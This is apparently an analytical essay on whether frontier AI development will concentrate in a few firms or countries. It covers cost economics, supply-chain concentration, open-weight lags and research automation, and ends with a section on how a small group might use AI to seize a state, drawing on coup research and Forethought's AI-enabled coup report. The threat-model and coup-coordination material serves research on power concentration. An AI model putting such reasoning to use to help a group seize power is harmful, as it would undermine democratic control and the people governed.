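| Number of firms | Left for each firm to cover its fixed cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | $50 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion |
| 4 | $12.5 billion |
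| 5 | $8 billion |
| 6 | $5.6 billion |

Five firms can break even with a fixed cost of $8 billion, but a sixth would push them all into loss. At $50 billion, only two can break even. Profits shrink quickly as firms enter because each newcomer takes a share of the customers and lowers the price. The fixed cost would have to fall by three-quarters to make room for twice as many firms.

Rising costs alone don't reduce the number of firms. If the fixed cost rises from $8 billion to $80 billion while customers' spending rises from $200 billion to $2 trillion, the market still supports five firms. People who argue that frontier AI will end up with one or two developers because each generation of models costs more than the last leave out the growth in customers' spending.

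In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. But in the third quarter it earned less revenue per dollar of compute and returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Costs may soon rise much further. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice what the company was earning in the second quarter. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute will serve customers, so not all of the spending is a fixed cost. But if five firms each had a fixed cost of $50 billion, customers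 would have to spend $1.25 trillion a year to keep them all in business.

The fixed cost is also a given in the model, but a real developer chooses how much to spend. If most customers want the best AI, each firm has a reason to outspend the others, and a bigger market gives them more to spend. If competition always drives the fixed cost up to a quarter of what customers spend, the market supports two firms no matter how large it grows.

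How many firms can survive also depends on how they compete. If AI models were interchangeable and firms undercut one another, the price would fall to the cost of serving customers. Nobody could then recover the cost of development, and all but one firm would have to leave. If AI models differ in ways that customers care about, firms can charge more, so more of them can survive. In the economic model, the share of revenue left after serving customers is 1/*n* with *n* firms, or 20% with five and 50% with two. By that formula, Anthropic's 85% would suggest something close to a monopoly, which it plainly doesn't have. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeds the compute it can get, and a shortage lets several sellers charge high prices at once.

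Finally, every firm in the model has to break even. In practice, Google can pay for frontier models out of its advertising revenue, a government can use taxes, and investors may accept years of losses. There can therefore be more developers than the formula allows, but the extra ones will mostly be organisations that were already rich.

### Who can raise the money

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported that by April they planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026. After their third-quarter results, that total was about $745 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts Amazon at about $220 billion, Alphabet at $200 billion,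 Microsoft at $175 billion and Meta at $150 billion.

Even these companies are reaching the limit of what they can fund from their own cash. In the first nine months of 2026 they invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same months of 2025, their operating cash exceeded their investment by $144 billion. They and the cloud company Oracle are borrowing to help pay for their investment. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

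These sums are not the cost of entering frontier AI, because cloud companies build data centres for all their customers. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Companies without a rich parent have also raised very large sums. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion, the largest stock-market flotation on record. It raised another $26 billion privately from seven companies. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The share price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to staff. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant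 Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may list in 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

Anthropic also had help with borrowing. Institutional investors lend the money for its Google-designed chips, and Broadcom and Google, which profit from the deal, take on part of the risk. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near future. That is reassuring for Anthropic, but a new company with no revenue would first have to persuade a supplier to take on part of the lenders' risk.

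High costs have pushed Anthropic to take money from a great many investors, but its seven founders have kept control. Although they own only about 10% of the company, a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

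### Where the market is most concentrated

Akimitsu compares the layers of the AI industry using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage shares of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so even the five-firm market in the simple model would qualify.

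| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |
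| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two. Gallium is a metal that some chips need. Akimitsu has no full index for AI chips themselves, but one firm sells about 86% of them, and that share alone gives a score of at least 7,396. All the figures are from July 2026 or from the latest annual data available then. Where a source groups small sellers together, Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so the true score can only be higher.

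He concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry. He calls a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra the most rigorous economics on this question. Korinek and Vipra argue that developers of general models benefit so much from scale in compute, data and talent that their market tends towards concentration. Both claims can be true, since a market can have many firms today and still be consolidating.

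But the score for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many different models. People who use such a service are unusually willing to switch, and a bank that buys directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in the data. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity, which is hard to reconcile with developers' revenues. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI had reportedly told investors that its own had reached $50 billion. For the index to fall below 1,800 on those figures, all other developers would need combined annual revenue of at least $93 billion. Akimitsu calls his figure a stand-in for the real market, and it is weak evidence that power over AI is widely spread.

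Frontier model releases are concentrated in two countries. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. The country-level index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. A person in Brazil could choose among a dozen developers and still depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing.

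A monopoly over an input gives its holder a different kind of power from a monopoly over AI. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the circuit-printing machines, can refuse to sell them, or its government can forbid the sales, but it can't use the machines to run anyone's government. Akimitsu argues that this kind of threat works through supply rather than price. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the product's cost by about 1%, but a factory that can't get the input at all has to stop. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

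Monopolies among suppliers could reduce the number of AI developers or help sustain it. In a shortage, a supplier will probably supply its biggest customers first. But a supplier also does better when several customers bid against one another than when a single buyer can dictate terms. TSMC and Nvidia therefore have a commercial reason to want more than one frontier developer to survive.

Nvidia's position may be weakening. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Google has begun selling TPUs directly to selected customers, and Anthropic runs its models on four lines of chips. But most advanced AI chips still need TSMC's packaging, so competition among chip designers doesn't remove that bottleneck.

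### Suppliers that are also owners and competitors

The layers overlap more than a table shows. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude, and build models that compete with it, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft also sells Anthropic computing power, resells Claude and competes with it, and was among the buyers in the private sale. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google while its own AI business competes with them.

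Two acquisitions have tied the layers more closely together. Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, the platform on which developers share models, and could make its own chips the easiest to use with the models there. SpaceX has bought Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, and could steer programmers towards its own model.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a company active at several layers can use them to protect itself. It can reserve scarce chips for its own use, spread its fixed costs over many services, offer free cloud computing to start-ups that then find it hard to leave, and build its model into software that people already have. Mint's comparison of company results in the spring of 2026 fits this account. Alphabet, which makes chips, cloud services and models, did better than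 companies that relied on others for some of them.

The worry is that a supplier could cut off a competitor's access to chips. Under Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. Anthropic could leave if it found cheaper chips, but SpaceX could also take its chips back for its own use.

Anthropic has longer contracts with its other suppliers, however, and those suppliers have a lot to lose. Anthropic is due to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, and Google has also made a great deal of money on its Anthropic shares. A company in that position earns something whether its own model or Anthropic's comes out ahead, so it has less reason to crush Anthropic and may have less reason to compete hard. Shared ownership could keep several developers in business while making them behave more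 like partners.

### How money draws in researchers and research

Expensive compute also affects who does research and what they study. According to Stanford figures cited by Marciniak, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. He also describes Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed's analysis of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences, which found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as deep learning spread, while middle- and lower-ranked universities lost it. Ahmed and Wahed identify unequal access to compute as an important cause. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams were becoming rarer in the fields that need the most compute, and warned that influential systems might get less independent scrutiny.

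Suppose a university group suspects that a common training method makes models deceptive. To test this, it would have to train several large models with and without the method, which it can't afford. A company offers it free cloud computing and access to a finished model, and the group publishes good papers on how that model behaves. Only a few companies can answer the original question, even though nobody has forbidden others from studying it. Marciniak adds that a university that does buy its own chips has less to spend on staff, teaching and other laboratories.

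Pay also draws researchers to the leading AI companies. Anthropic's flotation made thousands of its current and former staff millionaires on paper. A young researcher who chooses a university job gives up a large salary and the chance to work on the most capable systems.

Employees who leave an AI company can also start competitors. Anthropic's founders took what they had learned at OpenAI with them, and some of Anthropic's new millionaires will be able to pay for the early stages of a company themselves. If talent were a developer's main need, these departures might break up the market faster than money could consolidate it. But the need for compute makes it difficult to repeat what Anthropic did.

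Data may reinforce the advantage of large companies. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition drives its price towards zero. Journalists and scientists then earn little from producing it, and whoever can gather and process the most information captures most of its value. They warn that in the extreme case a few actors, or even one, could end up with nearly all the capital and information. But they acknowledge that AI developers' products can be copied too. Rival laboratories train their models on the output of the leading ones, which makes it hard for a leader to keep the whole benefit of its spending.

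### What keeps the market open

The price of a given level of capability tends to fall even as the cost of the best models rises. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of lower prices and greater efficiency. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of hardware now does more work.

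Cheaper AI can make the frontier matter less, even though it doesn't make the frontier easier to reach. A hospital that needs software to summarise patients' notes may find that last year's best model is good enough, and many companies can supply a model of that standard. Open-weight models add to the hospital's options, since they trail the leaders by some distance but cost nothing to license. As more customers settle for models that are good enough, less money is left to pay for frontier development. By the entry condition, this means fewer frontier developers, each with less hold over everybody else. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some investors already doubt whether Anthropic can withstand cheaper open-source competitors.

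Customers can also avoid depending on one developer by using several. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose a system in which "judge" models assess the strengths of thousands of other models, and a "router" sends each request to the most suitable one. A small company with an excellent model for tax law could then find customers without building a general chatbot. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a routing company, so they have an interest in the idea. They also concede that most people still use a single model for everything because it is easier. And if only two developers can build a model able to run a research project, a router can only send that work to one of those two.

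Anthropic is the best counterexample to the view that newcomers can no longer compete. It was founded six years after OpenAI, was worth around $20 billion as recently as 2024, and now competes with OpenAI on equal terms. But it started with hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that tried to follow it now would face rivals who spend that much on compute in a week or two. MiniMax and Z.ai, two publicly traded Chinese developers, show that newcomers can still build competitive businesses on much less, although neither has taken the lead.

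A financial crash could quickly change who can afford to develop frontier AI. Marciniak compares the AI boom with the telecommunications boom, when listed American companies raised their annual investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller firms failed, but their fibre-optic cables later carried internet traffic. A similar crash in AI might let new developers rent data centres cheaply, although AI chips lose their value much faster than cables do. It might equally leave frontier development to Google and Microsoft, which have other sources of income.

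The cost of frontier AI seems high enough to keep the number of leading developers small. The evidence that it will reduce them to one is much weaker, and power would be far more concentrated with one developer than with three. If one of three developers cuts off a newspaper or a ministry for political reasons, the customer can go to a competitor. An engineer who refuses to work on something can find another employer who needs the same skills. Three developers could collude more easily than a larger group, but each would know that the others might betray it. A single developer would face none of these checks. High costs alone would probably not produce one, because the leader would also have to stay far enough ahead that customers no longer regarded the others as substitutes.

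## Do the leaders pull away or do rivals catch up?

Rivals can learn from the leading AI developer, so they need fewer resources to repeat an advance than the leader needed to make it. But the leader can use its best AI for research, and may then reach the next advance before anyone has copied the last. So far, copying has kept the lead to a matter of months. The case for a lasting lead depends mostly on what would happen if AI took over the research.

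### How followers catch up

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the output of the leader's models. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead. Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers invent faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest firms can hire the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

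Developers can copy an advance more easily once someone has shown that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a follower that learned the full method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep working during that time. Leaders also copy followers, especially followers that publish their work.

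Training on a leader's output, usually called distillation, probably helps followers most. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Small distilled models also lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with nearly as many parameters as R1 uses at a time scored 62.1%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored 33.8%.

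A follower can only distil a model that it can use, however. A leader that keeps its best model to itself closes this route.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the lag as the number of days since a leader first released a model as good as a follower's new one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights in November. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, so it depends partly on when it is measured.

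Some comparisons cover only cyber abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks, and one almost seven months older on the break-in. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when Z.ai released it, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

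In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch AI's own cyber index to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further estimates. Together they give this picture:

| Date | Source | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
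| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

The tests in the table differ too much to establish a trend. Followers seem closer to the leaders on general tests than on specialised ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks.

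These estimates also measure how long ago the leader reached the level its rivals have now, while a would-be monopolist cares about how long rivals will need to match what it has today. The two periods are equal only if the followers keep up the leader's pace. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51 on another general index. By then the best closed model already scored 60. Epoch AI put the average gap in the first months of 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Followers may therefore need more than four months to match the leader's current models.

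The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection from news reports, and nobody has yet measured a lag that long for the newest models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as much as 14, so a nine-month lag would not be new.

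Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on what customers need. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the attention it received in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. But the newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making even more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

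### How often the lead changes hands

The leader's closest rivals are other American companies, not the open-weight models several months behind. The gaps among these companies are so small that the lead keeps changing. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score of any released model from August 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on 18 November. OpenAI regained the lead on 11 December, Google took it back on 19 February, and OpenAI recovered it two weeks later.

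The lead changed four times in seven months, but most of the margins were tiny. In December OpenAI's best model led Google's by less than one point, while the uncertainty in each score spanned about ten points. The data can't establish who was ahead on a given day, but they are much better evidence that nobody was far ahead.

The position was similar in late November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used index only at its most expensive setting, and tied with the other top models one setting lower.

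The lead has not changed hands between countries in this way. Every model to reach the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. A company that hopes to dominate the AI industry therefore faces much closer competition than a government that hopes to use the industry to dominate.

### How a gap in time becomes a gap in capability

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) of METR, which tests AI models, accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. She thinks this could stop being reassuring if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then represent far more progress. The leader's systems could become so much stronger than anyone else's that, as she puts it, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.

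If the catch-up lag is *L* and capability doubles every *T*, the leader's capability doubles *L*/*T* times during the lag, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*).

| Catch-up lag | Capability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 512 |

Suppose capability doubles every year until the leader automates its research and begins to work twelve times as fast. A follower four months behind continues at the old speed until it automates its own research four months later. By then the leader has made four years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is four doublings, so it is 16 times as capable as the follower. The follower then speeds up as well, but is still four months behind.

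If progress then hits a limit, the follower reaches the same limit four months after the leader and the advantage disappears. The opportunity is temporary unless the leader uses those months to do something others can't undo, or to stop them from following. The lag would grow if the follower lacked the compute to automate its research in the same way.

The formula holds only if "capability" is a quantity that can meaningfully double. The amount of research that a company's AI systems can do in a day qualifies, and so does effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index does not, because its zero point is arbitrary and a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that effective compute was growing more than 30-fold a year, including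 improvements made after the main training run. At that rate, a four-month lag means a threefold gap in effective compute, yet customers still treat the leading models as near substitutes.

A company with 16 times as many automated researchers as its rival may not gain much power from them, because it won't make 16 times as many discoveries if they all work on the same few problems. But a small lead can bring a lot of power, because a small improvement sometimes produces an entirely new ability. OpenAI measures how well its models predict the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If one such step gave a developer the ability to break into any computer network, a lead of weeks could matter a great deal.

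### Is AI already speeding up the leaders' research?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this, all from its own measurements. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's AI agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% of the time at launching them. In October, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay.

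This is fast improvement, but it implies a modest gain in speed. If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks and agents did their 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the work would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. The actual gain would be smaller, since people also have to check the agents' work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning, and that the tasks hardest to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

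The same reasoning explains why progress could accelerate suddenly. Each time the human share of the work halves, the maximum speed doubles. A twelve-fold speed-up, enough to turn yearly doublings into monthly ones, would require AI to do about 92% of the work. A company could automate half its research with little visible effect and then gain far more from automating most of the rest.

There is little evidence that AI-automated research has become self-reinforcing. OpenAI's text-prediction scores improved steeply in 2026, but the company attributes this mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also reports more experiments per researcher, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents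 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that such figures do not independently establish faster scientific progress. Anthropic, which publishes its own index of research automation, has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this could change soon. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that fundamental advances in training could come in rapid succession as early as 2027, as happened in mathematics once OpenAI's models became good enough. He has seen data that outsiders haven't, but his company is trying to raise money on the strength of its prospects. However, he also uses the forecast to argue for shared limits on development, which is unlikely to impress investors.

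### What the leaders keep to themselves

Comparisons of released models miss what developers hold back. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws, was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to its own staff and selected customers, and later to partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so they could fix their defences. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra more widely but restricted its cyber features.

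Such restrictions may not preserve a lead for long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview on flaws in Google's Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So about four months after Anthropic restricted its model, anyone with enough hardware could run one that nearly equalled it on this test. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in publicising the dangers of open ones, and Barry's broader comparison puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Even so, defenders could count on only a few months before a model that could build such attacks was openly available.

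Models that developers use only internally are harder to assess. OpenAI's graph of its text-prediction scores includes an unreleased model that, as thezvi observes, is a further step beyond GPT-6.2. If a leader uses each model privately for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models immediately, a measured lag of three months is really six. Followers may also hold models back, which would offset some of the difference.

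Secrecy helps a leader most if AI is doing the leader's research. The unreleased model can then work on its successor while rivals can't train their own models on its outputs. The leader gives up the revenue from selling the model, but it might accept that if it expected the successor to be worth far more. Cotra thinks a company in this position could develop weapons that threatened the US military, which is one reason she wants developers to sell whatever they use internally.

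### Could a small lead grow into dominance?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further than Cotra's point about a fixed lag, arguing that faster-than-exponential growth would turn a small early lead into a large one. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because the number of human researchers grows slowly. The amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. Once the two amounts are similar, total research effort would grow far faster, enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade.

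Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that starts 10% larger than another and grows at the same rate stays 10% larger. Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so that an economy of size 1 grows at 10% a year and one of size 2 at 20%. An economy that starts at size *x* has size *x*/(1 − 0.1*xt*) after *t* years. If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, this happens:

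| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Under the formula, the leader becomes infinitely large about a month after the end of year nine, so the formula must fail before then. The leader might still be far ahead when it fails.

The result depends on each economy growing only from its own resources. If new ideas speed up growth and spread between the economies, both grow at the same increasing rate and the leader stays 10% ahead. The argument for dominance therefore holds only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself, which AI developers have so far managed for only a few months at a time.

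Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, applies the idea to countries and argues that one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined without conquering anyone. A country with a quarter of world output produces a third as much as everyone else together, so it would have to triple its output relative to theirs to match them. If it grew at 30% a year while the others grew at 3%, it would pass them in just under five years.

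But five years is a long time for other countries to do nothing. If they followed the same path seven months later, the leading country could overtake them only once its output was tripling every seven months. Growth that fast is hard to imagine, given the long wait to connect new power plants to the grid. Robots might build factories much faster than people, but they would need factories, metals and energy themselves. The argument is much stronger if other countries can't follow at all, because they lack the chips or because the leader denies them access to its AI.

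The need to run experiments could also slow the research that is supposed to start the process. A laboratory whose chips can run 100 large experiments a month gains little from AI that can design 5,000. It benefits from choosing the best 100, but it still has to wait for the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress would be less explosive wherever experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This may hold back AI research less than medicine. Pachocki notes that the field has often missed simple insights for years, and AI might find more of them through reasoning alone.

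These limits make a sudden, overwhelming lead less likely, but followers would still be at a disadvantage. If compute limits research, the company with the most chips can run the most experiments and the most automated researchers. Epoch AI expects that leaders could widen their advantage this way even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

An advantage in chips is also much harder to copy than one in software. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China could partly compensate by making more chips, smuggling them in, or renting them abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but that China's chances of catching up in chip production improve over longer periods.

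## How could a small group use AI to seize a state?

A company with a long lead in AI could grow very rich without governing anyone. To take over a state, its leaders would need soldiers, police and officials to obey them instead of the government, and until now that has required many people to cooperate. Whether AI could make their cooperation unnecessary depends on what those people contribute to a coup.

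### Why plotters have needed other people

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government, often within a day or two. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the limits on his power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts with loyal judges. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

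In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the views that it is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. Officers who back the loser may face a firing squad, and few want to shoot their own countrymen, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with their choice.

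Suppose an army has ten battalions. The first will rebel on its own, the second will join once one other has rebelled, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten rebel, although nine of them would never have started a revolt. If the third battalion waits for three others instead of two, the revolt stops at two battalions and the army looks loyal.

This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. It also explains how the stronger side can lose. In Moscow in 1991, the hardliners who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's supporters spread the impression that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. According to Orbach's account of Singh's research, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

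Orbach accepts most of this theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians, partly because seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers had some chance of success until the emperor, whose authority even they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh would have advised. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

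Plotters who seize a state still need other people to stay in power. Political scientists call the people whose support keeps a ruler in office his winning coalition, and some classify governments by its size. A dictator may need only a few hundred generals, officials and businessmen, but they in turn need others to carry out their orders. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent had spread through so much of society.

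The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes her one exception, that robot soldiers might let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969) cited a forecast that such soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years". They still haven't more than half a century later, which is a good reason to be wary of predicted dates in this subject.

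### What the AI would have to be able to do

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in effect extends Arendt's exception from soldiers to everyone else a ruler needs. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running public services, persuading people and hacking. The AI would also have to control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

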